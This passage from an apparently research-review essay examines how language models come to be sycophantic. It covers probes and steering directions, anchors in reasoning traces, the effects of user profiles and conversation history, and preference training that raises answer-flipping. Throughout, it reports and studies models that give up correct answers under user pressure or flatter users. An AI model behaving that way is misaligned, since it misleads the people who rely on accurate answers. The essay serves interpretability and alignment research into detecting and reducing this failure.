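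These results don't obviously fit together. Chen and colleagues locate the opinion in attention heads, Noël locates the behaviour in an MLP, and Genadi and colleagues found that steering MLPs had little effect. The heads may pass the opinion to a later MLP, which turns it into agreement. Even then, the behaviour would come from a pathway of several components, and a direction in any one of them would capture only part of it.

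### One direction or several

Yielding on a fact and adopting a user's opinion may involve different directions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected examples of both and trained a probe on each. The scores below give the probability that a probe ranks a random sycophantic example above a random resistant one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

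| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, each probe worked nearly as well on the other kind of sycophancy, but in Llama it did much worse. The opinion and factual steering vectors were also similar in Gemma but not in Llama, with cosine similarities of 0.84 and −0.11 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). In Llama, the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual vector changed it by only 19. Baez and colleagues recorded these activations after the reply had ended, so the probes may partly reflect how each model words its concessions, though the steering results are harder to explain that way.

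In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divide sycophancy by motive instead of subject. They gave Gemma-2 personas that agreed out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and tested each in 948 social situations. A language model that saw only the replies identified the category 57.8% of the time, while probes on the activations did so perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The probes may have just detected the persona instructions, but they still reached 96.7% without personas, when only the situations differed. That result could still depend on how the situations were worded.

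Jain and colleagues also found that steering and ablation can give conflicting results. Adding the approval-seeking directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour that the persona caused, compared with 86% for the warm persona and 40% for the conflict-avoiding one. Yet removing the directions from a sycophantic run changed the output less than 7% as much as blanking out the whole layer. They conclude that the model stores the same information in several ways. However, they removed the directions at one layer and only at the last token, so later layers could have recovered the information from earlier tokens. Jalal-Kamali's ablation of the clarifying-question direction partly avoided this problem by covering every layer.

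The type of cue matters too. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", Chen and colleagues found that just four of the ten most influential heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer. Some of the other six carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. Aamir and Adil found that models also differ in which objections change their answers. Simple doubt flipped Qwen2.5-1.5B's answer in 49.7% of cases and an emotional appeal did so in 37.7%, but for Llama-3.2-1B the figures were 37.8% and 52.4%.

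All of this is compatible with the representation-driven account, because a model could have several components that were all present before the conversation, but it makes the account harder to test. If researchers ablate one direction and the sycophancy continues, the loop may be responsible, or another component may have taken over.

### A null result in two small models

The representation-driven account depends most on there being a direction at the end of the user's objection, before the model starts its reply. Aamir and Adil looked for one in the residual stream at that point and found almost nothing.

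The score of 0.81 from their pilot on Qwen was in-sample, meaning they tested the direction on the same conversations they had used to build it. With only 52 conversations, some direction will separate almost any two groups, even if the labels are meaningless. When they increased the sample to 355 conversations, the in-sample score fell to 0.62.

They then applied three checks, along with a passing score of 0.70 that they had set in advance:

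- **Cross-validation.** They left out one question at a time, built the direction from the others, and scored it on the conversations about the missing question. Leaving out single conversations would have been too easy, because all the conversations about a question begin with the same text. The best layer scored 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama.
- **Shuffled labels.** They randomly reassigned the labels "flip" and "hold" within each question and repeated the whole procedure, 20 times over. Meaningless labels scored about 0.50 in Qwen, and two standard deviations above that was 0.574. The real score of 0.582 only just exceeded this threshold. Llama's 0.548 was below its threshold of 0.581.
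- **Positive control.** They used the same procedure to find a direction for whether the prompt contained an objection at all. It scored 1.000 in both models, so the method can find a direction when there is a strong one.

(The 0.58 comes from the larger sample, so it isn't directly comparable with the pilot's 0.81.)

The positive control is an easy test, since an objection adds a whole message to the prompt. It rules out a broken pipeline but doesn't show that the method would detect something subtle. A stronger criticism is that Aamir and Adil compared flips and holds on the same question, which removes differences between questions. If the models mostly give way on facts they are unsure of, this comparison would discard much of the signal. But when Aamir and Adil pooled all the questions, the cross-validated scores were still only 0.56 and 0.58.

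The null result is also narrow, showing only that no single strong direction at the last position predicts whether the model flips. Aamir and Adil always had the software choose the most likely token, so the prompt and the weights completely determined the outcome. That outcome could still depend on attention heads, a combination of directions, or computation that happens only as the model writes. Larger models may differ. At the same position in Llama-3-8B, Buchan's probe predicted agreement on new topics with a score of 0.81, but it predicted agreement with true and false statements alike, so it may have detected how plausible the statement was.

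### Whether the model commits before it replies

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, so researchers can look for the point where the model gives in to the user. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four of these models. In each conversation, the user expressed uncertainty or described a personal stake, then suggested a wrong answer to a science question that the model could normally answer.

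For each sentence in the reasoning, Duszenko had the model continue 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. The sentence's importance is the difference in how often the model reached the correct answer:

$$\text{Imp}(s_k) = \text{accuracy without } s_k - \text{accuracy with } s_k$$

A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if writing it lowers the chance of a correct answer by at least 50 percentage points (an importance of 0.5 or more). In one example, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about plate boundaries. The model reasoned correctly until its fifth sentence, which mentioned the tsunami and leaned towards the user's answer. In the Llama-based model, 87% of sycophantic replies contained at least one anchor, usually 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning.

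Duszenko then trained probes at the end of the prompt and at the anchor. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | End of prompt | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 72.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2% | 74.1% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7% | 78.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% |

Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it. Sycophancy does seem to build up during the reasoning, but the prompt matters more than this conclusion suggests. In three of the four models, the probe had gained more than half of its advantage over guessing before the model wrote a word. Token sampling was also partly random, so the same prompt could lead to either outcome, and even a perfect reading of the activations would sometimes have failed to predict which.

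The rise in accuracy may also come partly from the text. By the time the model reaches an anchor, it has begun to write sycophantic sentences, which a probe can detect. In a related test, a classifier given only the words beat the activation probe in Falcon, 75.9% to 67.2%. In the Llama-based model, the probe did better, 91.9% to 76.7%, so in that model at least, the activations contained information that the classifier could not get from the words.

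These results are evidence against the version of the representation-driven account in which the model's agreement is determined before it starts to reply. They are much weaker evidence against a fixed component, because the weights could contain one that acts again at every token, whenever the reasoning touches on the user's view. Genadi and colleagues found attention heads that behave roughly like this. While the model writes its second answer, these heads attend mostly to the user's objection and to the model's own apology.

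But if the component also responds to the apology, the model's words help to cause its next ones. This is the self-copying version of the loop-driven account within a single reply, and it means the user's cue acts partly through the model's own text. The representation-driven account remains distinct only if the cue causes most of the sycophancy directly and the model's own text adds little. Chen and colleagues provide good evidence for that when the answer is a single letter, but they began each reply with "I believe the answer is (", which left the model no room to write anything first. Duszenko's models could write at length before answering, and a sentence near the start often determined the answer.

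## What each account predicts for each experiment

While a chat model's weights are frozen, its only record of a conversation is the text. Given a context C, the probability that the model writes a reply with the tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$ is

$$P(r \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(r_i \mid C, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

The right-hand side does not depend on how C came about. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) states this point formally. Any model of this kind is equivalent to a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one, and the states are the possible contexts. Suppose one user spends an hour pressuring the model about the Rhine, and another loads the same transcript into a fresh copy, with the same markers for who wrote what. If no outside memory adds anything to the context, both copies are equally likely to give in at the next message.

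(Hosted models blur this slightly. The software developer Simon Willison passes on the explanation that a server processes more requests together when it is busy, and that this can change the output for an identical prompt. Researchers can avoid the problem by running an open model themselves.)

The loop can therefore influence the model only through the text it leaves behind, and the text can influence the reply only through activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, note that the next token's probabilities depend only on the final vector at the last position. They prove that, for almost every setting of the weights, two different prompts produce different final vectors. In billions of comparisons across six models, they find no two prompts with the same final vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text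 Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to the output probabilities. Both proofs treat the numbers in a model as exact, although real hardware rounds them.

Almost any edit to the context, even a comma, changes the activations and therefore slightly changes the probabilities of the next reply. This means that the loop and a representation both matter in nearly every conversation, and no experiment could show otherwise. Each account therefore needs a narrower claim that could turn out to be false.

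### Claims that can fail

To test the representation-driven account, researchers have to choose a direction v before they run any long conversations. They might extract it from single exchanges and then keep it fixed. The account predicts that ablating v prevents most flips and is as effective at the sixth turn as at the second.

Aamir and Adil show how such a claim can fail early. They committed in advance to running an ablation only if their direction reached the passing score. It didn't reach that score in either model, so they never ran the ablation. Without a commitment like this, researchers could keep trying directions until one seemed to work.

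The ablation must also preserve warranted agreement, because a model that disagrees with everything would also have a low flip rate. Buchan found that sycophantic agreement and agreement with facts occupied different regions of Llama-3-8B's activation space, but that the steering direction overlapped equally with both. An ablation experiment therefore needs to include true statements from the user and test whether the model still agrees with them.

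Even a clear failure would be evidence only against the chosen direction. Jain and colleagues found that flattery and group pressure moved a model's activations along different sets of directions, so a direction extracted from replies to flattery might have no effect when the user just keeps objecting. The fairest test uses the same kind of cue in the long conversation as was used to extract the direction.

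The loop-driven account predicts that sycophancy grows through interaction, so the same objection must make the model change its answer more often after five rounds of argument than after five equally long rounds about something else. If it doesn't, the account is wrong for that model and that kind of argument. The user can't offer new evidence during the rounds, since that could justify a change of answer.

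The loop-driven account does not require sycophancy to keep growing indefinitely. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far the token probabilities of three open models strayed from GPT-4.1's while the models played customers of shops and airlines. The gap mostly hovered around a steady level. A large gap also tended to shrink at the next turn, which they took as a sign of a force that pulls the model back. But random noise would produce the same pattern, even around a slowly rising average. Still, sycophancy could plausibly level off in a similar way, so the test has to cover the first few turns, because a flat stretch between turns 10 and 20 would be weak evidence against the loop-driven account.

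### The mediated account

The mediated account requires that accumulated interaction increases the strength along v and that this increase causes the additional flips. The loop and the direction could both play a part even if one of these links were missing.

A simple equation shows how the three accounts differ. Let $L_t$ be the log-odds that the model flips at turn t in reply to the same objection, and let $s_t$ be the strength along v just before it replies. Then

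$$L_t = b + k\,s_t + g\,(t-1), \qquad s_t = s_1 + r\,(t-1)$$

Here k is the change in the log-odds per unit of strength, and r is how much the strength grows each turn. The log-odds also grow by g each turn through routes that bypass v, so they rise by $kr + g$ per turn. The constant b is the log-odds at the first turn without v.

- On the loop-driven account, g is positive and $kr$ is close to zero.
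- On the representation-driven account, $k s_1$ is large, while r and g are close to zero.
- On the mediated account, $kr$ is positive and g is close to zero.

Real growth is unlikely to follow a straight line, and both $kr$ and g may well be above zero. Their relative sizes would then be the useful result.

Every effect of the context passes through activations, so the term g must stand for activity that v doesn't capture. If someone later found a direction that did capture it, the same data would support a mediated account with the new direction. The difference between the loop-driven and mediated accounts therefore depends on the choice of v. I think the loop-driven account is best read as predicting that no single direction found beforehand mediates most of the growth.

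There is some precedent for text acting gradually through a direction. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model read stories sentence by sentence and rate how happy or sad each one was so far. Linear probes on the activations predicted the ratings, and steering towards an emotion shifted the ratings over the course of the story. The ratings went up and down with the plot, unlike the smooth curves produced by lists of examples. A single argument about the Rhine could be just as uneven, so any estimate of growth per turn should be averaged over many conversations.

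### The predictions

In all four experiments the weights are frozen, and v is a direction that the researchers chose beforehand.

| Experiment | Loop-driven | Representation-driven | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the final objection and change the earlier exchange | Flip risk changes a lot | Flip risk hardly changes | Flip risk changes a lot, and so does the strength along v |
| Repeat the objection and count turns | Log-odds of a flip rise | Log-odds stay level | Log-odds rise together with the strength along v |
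| Delete the earlier exchange and keep the objection | Flip risk returns to its first-turn level | Flip risk hardly changes | Flip risk and strength along v both return to their first-turn levels |
| Ablate v throughout the conversation | The rise continues | Flips become rare from the first turn | The rise disappears |

**Changing the context.** Suppose two histories end with the same objection, but the assistant has hedged in one and held firm in the other. The loop-driven account predicts more flips after the hedging. The representation-driven account predicts about the same number, because the cue is the same. The user's messages must match across the two histories, since an opinion stated in the first message remains in the context and could still activate the component. The mediated account predicts the same behaviour as the loop-driven one, so researchers have to record activations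 to tell them apart.

Researchers can write these histories themselves, because the model's next reply depends only on the text. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed a conversation about machine consciousness that Gemma 3 had not taken part in. By the end, Gemma's activations represented false answers on the topic as factual. A conversation that Gemma did take part in, with nearly the same user messages, had a similar effect.

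**Counting turns.** If each objection is the same cue and the component responds to it in the same way, repetition shouldn't raise the log-odds. But an attention head could add up all the objections in the context. The growth would then come from accumulated interaction acting through an internal component, as the mediated account describes. The per-turn flip risk can also mislead, because it covers only conversations that have not flipped yet. The facts that the model is least sure of drop out first, so the measured risk can fall even if the effect of each objection stays constant.

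**Resetting.** The informative version of this experiment keeps the question, the model's first answer and the latest objection, and deletes everything in between. If the component responds only to the latest objection, this deletion should make little difference. Deleting the whole argument, including the objection, can't separate the accounts, because it restores the original context and with it the original probabilities. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) found that removing the history restored normal behaviour in all 14 model-dataset pairings, while instructions that left the history in place did so in only two or three.

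**Ablating the direction.** On the loop-driven account, ablation might lower the flip risk somewhat at every turn, but the risk would still rise over turns. The other two accounts both predict that the risk stays low and flat under ablation. Of these two, only the mediated account predicts that the risk rises without ablation, so the experiment has to cross ablation with the number of turns. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports a fairly similar experiment, in which copies of Llama-3-8B kept converging on a narrow range of ideas even when steered against a sycophancy direction. However, that experiment measured loss of variety rather than flips, and the steering only weakened the direction.

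### A model in which context and steering add up

The equation for the three accounts resembles one that researchers have already tested, though not on sycophancy. In the belief-dynamics model that Bigelow and colleagues proposed in 2025, the log-odds that a language model acts according to a concept c, such as a narcissistic persona, are

$$\log \frac{P(c)}{1 - P(c)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

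N is the number of examples of the persona in the context, and m is how strongly the researchers steer towards it. The log-odds with no examples and no steering are b, while a and γ convert steering and examples, respectively, into log-odds. The exponent α discounts later examples. If α is 0, every example counts equally, and if α is 0.5, it takes four times as many examples to double the effect.

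Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating. Examples are evidence for the persona, and steering changes the prior, which is how probable the persona was before any evidence. One consequence is that steering moves the whole curve up or down by the same amount, however long the context is. Another is a formula for the crossover point, the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

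$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

They tested this on five personas, each with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. For each persona, they fitted the four constants at some steering strengths and predicted the crossover points at others. The predictions correlated with the observed points at 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. That is impressive for a formula with four constants, because a small error in the log-odds can move the crossover by many examples.

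The formula has limits. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards 50–50 regardless of context, and steering had no clear effect in one other model, phi-4-mini. The formula also describes averages over many contexts better than single contexts. Every example in the persona experiments pointed the same way, whereas a model in an argument also produces evidence against the user each time it holds firm.

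Even if the formula carries over to sycophancy, with objections in place of examples, it won't separate the loop-driven account from the mediated one. Steering by a fixed amount shifts $L_t$ equally at every turn, whether or not the growth passes through v. Genadi and colleagues also steered by adding a constant multiple of their probe direction, so running their intervention over a longer conversation would have the same problem. Ablation can separate the two accounts because it removes whatever has built up along v.

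### An illustrative example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose the log-odds of a flip are −2 at the first turn, which is a 12% chance, and rise by 0.5 with each turn. They reach 0, or even odds, at turn 5. Steering against v now lowers the log-odds by 1. They start at −3 and reach 0 at turn 7, so the steering buys two turns, but the slope is still 0.5. (In the crossover formula, N is the number of turns after the first, γ is 0.5 and α is 0, and N* moves from 4 to 6.)

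| Case | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising, no intervention | −2 (12%) | −1 (27%) | 0 (50%) | 1 (73%) |
| Rising, steered by −1 | −3 (5%) | −2 (12%) | −1 (27%) | 0 (50%) |
| Zero slope, no intervention | −2 (12%) | −2 (12%) | −2 (12%) | −2 (12%) |
| Slope removed by ablation | −3 (5%) | −3 (5%) | −3 (5%) | −3 (5%) |

The representation-driven account predicts a zero slope. The mediated account predicts that the log-odds rise without intervention and stay flat at −3 under ablation. The value is −3 because, in this example, v already contributed 1 to the log-odds at the first turn.

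Now suppose v contributes the same 1 at every turn and the growth does not pass through it, as on the loop-driven account. Ablating v would then give the same numbers as steering by −1, and the odds would still become even at turn 7.

All three accounts predict that ablation lowers the flip risk at turn 1 from 12% to 5%. Most steering results on sycophancy come from single exchanges, so they could look the same whichever account is correct.

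### Why the scale matters

The mediated account predicts that ablation changes the slope of the flip risk, and comparing two slopes depends on whether the risk is measured as a percentage or in log-odds. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether the risk rises at all, because a higher percentage always means higher log-odds.

In the example, steering lowers the log-odds by 1 at every turn. This lowers the flip risk by 7 percentage points at turn 1, 15 at turn 3 and 23 at turn 5. A researcher using these figures could conclude that v matters more as the conversation goes on, and therefore that the loop works through v. Another could calculate, also correctly, that the share of flips steering prevents falls from 60% at turn 1 to 32% at turn 7, and conclude the opposite.

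Statisticians say that two factors interact when their effects don't add. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes the effects add. In their lung cancer example, the risk relative to unexposed non-smokers was 10.2 for people exposed to asbestos, 21.7 for smokers and 43.1 for people with both exposures. Adding the two excess risks predicts a combined relative risk of 30.9, and multiplying the two relative risks predicts 221. The observed 43.1 was well below 221 and not significantly different from 30.9, so whether asbestos and smoking interact depends on whether "no interaction" means that excess risks add or that relative risks multiply.

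Something similar happens when people judge statements they have seen before. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reanalysed experiments in which repetition made statements seem truer. Measured in percentages, repetition had its largest effect on statements that people were unsure about. On a probit scale, which converts percentages using the normal distribution, a constant effect fitted best. The paper also shows that an effect that is constant in probits is not constant in log-odds, so whether an effect looks constant can depend on the choice of scale, even among scales without a floor or ceiling.

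Log-odds are a reasonable choice for language models because, apart from a rescaling step, the log-odds between two possible next tokens are a linear function of the final vector. A fixed push on that vector changes them by a fixed amount. This argument is weaker when the push comes at an earlier layer or when a flip is a judgment about a whole paragraph, but percentages have even less support.

More data won't solve the problem. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, points out that any non-linear change of scale will turn purely additive effects into a statistically significant interaction if the sample is large enough. Sycophancy researchers could easily reach that sample size by simulating conversations. They need to commit to a scale before they see the results, and ideally also to the smallest change in slope they would count as evidence.

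Sometimes a pattern holds in log-odds as well as in percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues found that steering lowered sycophancy by more percentage points where it had started higher (correlation 0.75). Part of that correlation is unavoidable, since a rate of 30% can't fall by 40 points. But a constant shift in log-odds would not have made the final rates converge as they did, unless those rates were close to zero.

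If steering raises the flip risk at one turn and lowers it at another, no scale that keeps the order of the percentages can make the effect constant. Lampinen and colleagues found such a reversal in Gemma 3. Steering along a direction that normally made the model answer "yes" had the opposite effect after a long conversation in which the assistant had claimed spiritual powers, though it still worked as expected after a conversation about consciousness. They tested only a few conversations, and the direction wasn't one for sycophancy, but the result is a problem for any experiment that relies on a direction found beforehand. If ablating v fails to stop the rise, the rise may not depend on v, or v may represent something different at turn 7 than it did at turn 1. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to check at each turn that v still predicts flips on new questions and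 that steering along it still has the expected effect.

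## Keeping the weights fixed and changing the context

Suppose two copies of a model receive the same wrong claim about the Rhine, but one copy's prompt starts with a paragraph describing the user. If that copy agrees with the claim more often over many samples, the paragraph must have caused the difference. Retraining can't be the immediate cause, because both copies have the same weights.

But this wouldn't show that a loop was operating. A developer can write such a paragraph without using anything from the model's replies, and it could be another cue for the internal component that the representation-driven account describes. To learn about the loop, researchers need to know where the context came from as well as what it contains, and in most experiments of this kind they fixed the context in advance.

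### Profiles and prewritten conversations

The largest such experiment is in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta paper by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026). They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each containing a claim designed to draw inappropriate agreement. They generated each message to suit one of 953 invented people, each with a one-paragraph profile and a long chat history. A language model judged whether each reply failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, and it agreed with human experts on 92.9% of 99 held-out examples.

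The researchers used 13 conditions. Three had no earlier conversation, and the message came alone, with the person's own profile, or with the profile of someone very different. The other ten paired each of five conversations, all about 32,000 tokens long, with either the person's own profile or none. The table gives the average change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points.

| Conversation before the message | Change without a profile | Further change from adding the profile |
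|---|---|---|
| None | (baseline) | +7.0 |
| Maths, science and coding questions | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| The person's own chats | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| A different person's chats | +2.2 | +2.8 |
| Half own chats, half technical text | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| One-tenth own chats, the rest technical text | +2.4 | +2.0 |

The matched profile on its own had the largest effect, +6.97 points, and raised the rate in all 14 models. The wrong person's profile added 0.35 points, within the margin of error. Personal conversations added about 2 points, while the same amount of technical text lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so a long context doesn't by itself make these models more agreeable.

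All 14 models received the same prewritten conversation histories, and each wrote a single reply at the end. None of the turns in those histories were responses to the model being tested, so the 7-point increase did not require feedback.

The results for the mixtures also fit a cue better than a gradual build-up of pressure. If personal conversation built up pressure, a history with ten times as much of it should have a larger effect. But the history with one-tenth personal chats raised agreement slightly more than the history made up entirely of them. However, a tenth of 32,000 tokens is still 3,200, so the effect could have built up and levelled off before that point.

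A different person's chats worked at least as well as the user's own, so the effect can't depend on the model learning who the user is. One possible explanation is that the assistant was warm in the personal chats and dry in the technical ones, and the models continued in the same tone. That would be a form of self-copying, although the models would be copying replies they hadn't written. The experiment can't test this, because the user's messages and the assistant's always changed together.

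Most of the profile effect must come from something other than profiles saying that the user finds disagreement uncomfortable. A model that agreed with such a user might just be doing what it was told, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored the profiles for this discomfort. On average, adding the matched profile multiplied the odds of inappropriate agreement by 1.58, and each standard deviation increase in the score multiplied that effect by only 1.07.

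It is less clear whether a long conversation weakens the effect of a profile. The profile's average effect fell from 7.0 percentage points to 3.9 after technical text and to 1.8 after the person's own chats. But in log-odds, the estimated weakening was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The models' baseline rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so an average in percentage points mostly reflects the more susceptible models. The profile added 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus.

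The wording of the message mattered more than any of the histories. With no added context, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% when the user sounded closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user sounded open to it. A cue in a single message can have about three times the effect of the most influential profile condition.

### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversation histories, whereas the Meta histories were synthetic. They came from 38 American college students, who used GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they liked over two weeks. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens.

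The researchers then gave these conversations to five models, followed by requests for personal advice. They adapted the ten requests from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint at any fault on the user's part. In other conditions, a model saw only a memory profile built from the student's conversation, or unrelated synthetic chats of the same length about facts and writing tasks. Three models became more sycophantic even after the unrelated chats. Changes are in percentage points.

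| Model | Rate with no context | Unrelated chats | Student's conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |

Claude Sonnet 4 rose by 2 points with the conversations and by 33 with the profiles. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

The large profile effects agree with the Meta results, but the prompt here also told the model to personalize its reply, and Jain, Park and colleagues suspect that this instruction caused much of the effect. They also generated their profiles with a simple extraction prompt, whereas *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests three dedicated memory systems.

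The results for unrelated text are harder to reconcile, since it raised sycophancy in three models here but slightly lowered the average in the Meta experiment. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe reports Jain's suggestion that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. The Meta experiment is evidence against that as a general rule, because conversations of equal length had opposite effects depending on their content. More likely, the content of a text can affect the answer even when it is unrelated to the question. A series of worked maths solutions may make a model more likely to check claims, while friendly help with an email may make it more agreeable.

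The two studies also measured different things. A model can fail the advice test just by leaving a criticism out of a reply of at most 75 words, which may be easier than endorsing a false claim. The Llama result needs particular caution, because 55% of the unrelated chats and 38% of the students' conversations made the model produce nonsense. The researchers excluded those cases, but a milder form of the same problem might have made the model miss what was wrong with the user's behaviour in the cases they kept.

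The GPT-4.1 Mini row is the most interesting one for the loop-driven account, because only that model saw its own earlier replies and the students' real reactions to them. If live interaction makes a model more sycophantic, these histories should have raised the rate more than synthetic chats of the same length, but they raised it by 4 points, compared with 5 for the synthetic chats. This is only weak evidence against the loop. The students mostly asked for help with ordinary tasks, and the advice questions were unrelated to those conversations, so there may have been no disagreement for a loop to build on.

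In a separate test, students rated how closely the models' explanations of political issues matched their own views. Adding a student's conversation to the context made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model could infer the student's politics from it. Each one-step increase in the student's rating of the inference's accuracy was associated with a closer match, by 0.20 points on a four-point scale for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. For this kind of sycophancy, the conversation seems to matter mainly as a source of information about the user.

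### Keeping the context fixed and changing the weights

The converse experiment keeps the test messages the same and changes the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 3B. For each training prompt, the model wrote several replies, a second model scored them against a rubric, and training made the higher-scoring replies more likely. The rubrics came in pairs, one rewarding a value such as supportiveness or social harmony and the other rewarding its opposite.

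After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to favour these values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap grew steadily from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 points at the end, when it was positive for all 20 pairs.

This shows that training can produce sycophancy even when the prompt used to generate the rubrics doesn't mention it. But the researchers deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and some of the rubrics came close to requiring it. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions.

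Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. In their fixed two-turn test, a model answers an exam question correctly and the user then objects. OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published each stage of its training, changed its answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. This training teaches the model to favour one of two replies to each prompt.

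Much of the increase came from data in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred reply and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected one. Training on this data alone gave a flip rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's replies were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%, with the same prompts, replies and test. The full preference dataset contained no clear examples of a model giving in to a user's objection, so OLMo seems to have picked up the difference between the two Qwen models, the larger of which was 22.5 times as sycophantic.

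The 0.6% isn't necessarily an improvement, because a model that ignored every objection would also score close to zero.

Human preferences can have a similar effect. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to models fine-tuned on people's ratings and to models with no such training. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, even after allowing for length. Each person chatted freely with every model, so the contexts differed after the opening message, and some of the gap could have developed during the conversations.

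Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human preferences and found that the preferred reply was only slightly more likely to be the more agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest when the user's claim was valid and agreeing was appropriate. The common explanation that raters teach models to flatter them may therefore be too simple, although a model trained on such data could still learn to agree more generally.

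The best-known real case of the outer loop is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Although the problem came from a change to the weights, OpenAI first changed the context by editing the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the earlier model.

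None of this favours either account of what happens within a conversation, since training could have strengthened whichever mechanism is at work there.

### Factual sycophancy as a form of updating

If a component in the weights makes a model adopt the user's claims, it may also have other functions. Shapira and colleagues argue that it does, and that factual sycophancy occurs when the generally useful process of revising answers in light of new information relies too heavily on what the user says.

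They took exam questions that four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, had answered correctly. To each question they added a sentence endorsing a particular wrong answer, and they varied the source it was attributed to. The models followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools far more often than they followed the user. They followed the user more often than they followed an unnamed friend, so the user has some special influence. When a source's accuracy was given as 20%, 50% or 90%, the models adopted its answer more often at higher accuracies. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers mostly switched to the source's.

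Shapira and colleagues also varied the audience. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect in both conditions. The models could identify who would receive the answer and could use that information in a separate task where it affected their score, so they had not simply overlooked the instruction.

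This is good evidence that the models also agree when no approval is available, but weaker evidence about why they agree. Someone who learned to be polite to please their parents may be just as polite when their parents are away, and training for approval could leave a model with a similar habit.

The same pattern appears across models. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a reliable source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus rejected many good suggestions from users along with the bad ones.

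### Removing a thousand weights

To test whether the two behaviours share machinery, Shapira and colleagues removed weights from two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples in which each model had given in to the user and scored each weight w by

$$S(w) = -\,w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

averaged over the examples. Here ℓ is the loss on the sycophantic reply, which rises as the reply becomes less likely. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −w, so the score estimates how much the loss would rise. For instance, if a weight is 0.02 and the derivative is −5, removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.1, which makes the reply roughly 10% less likely.

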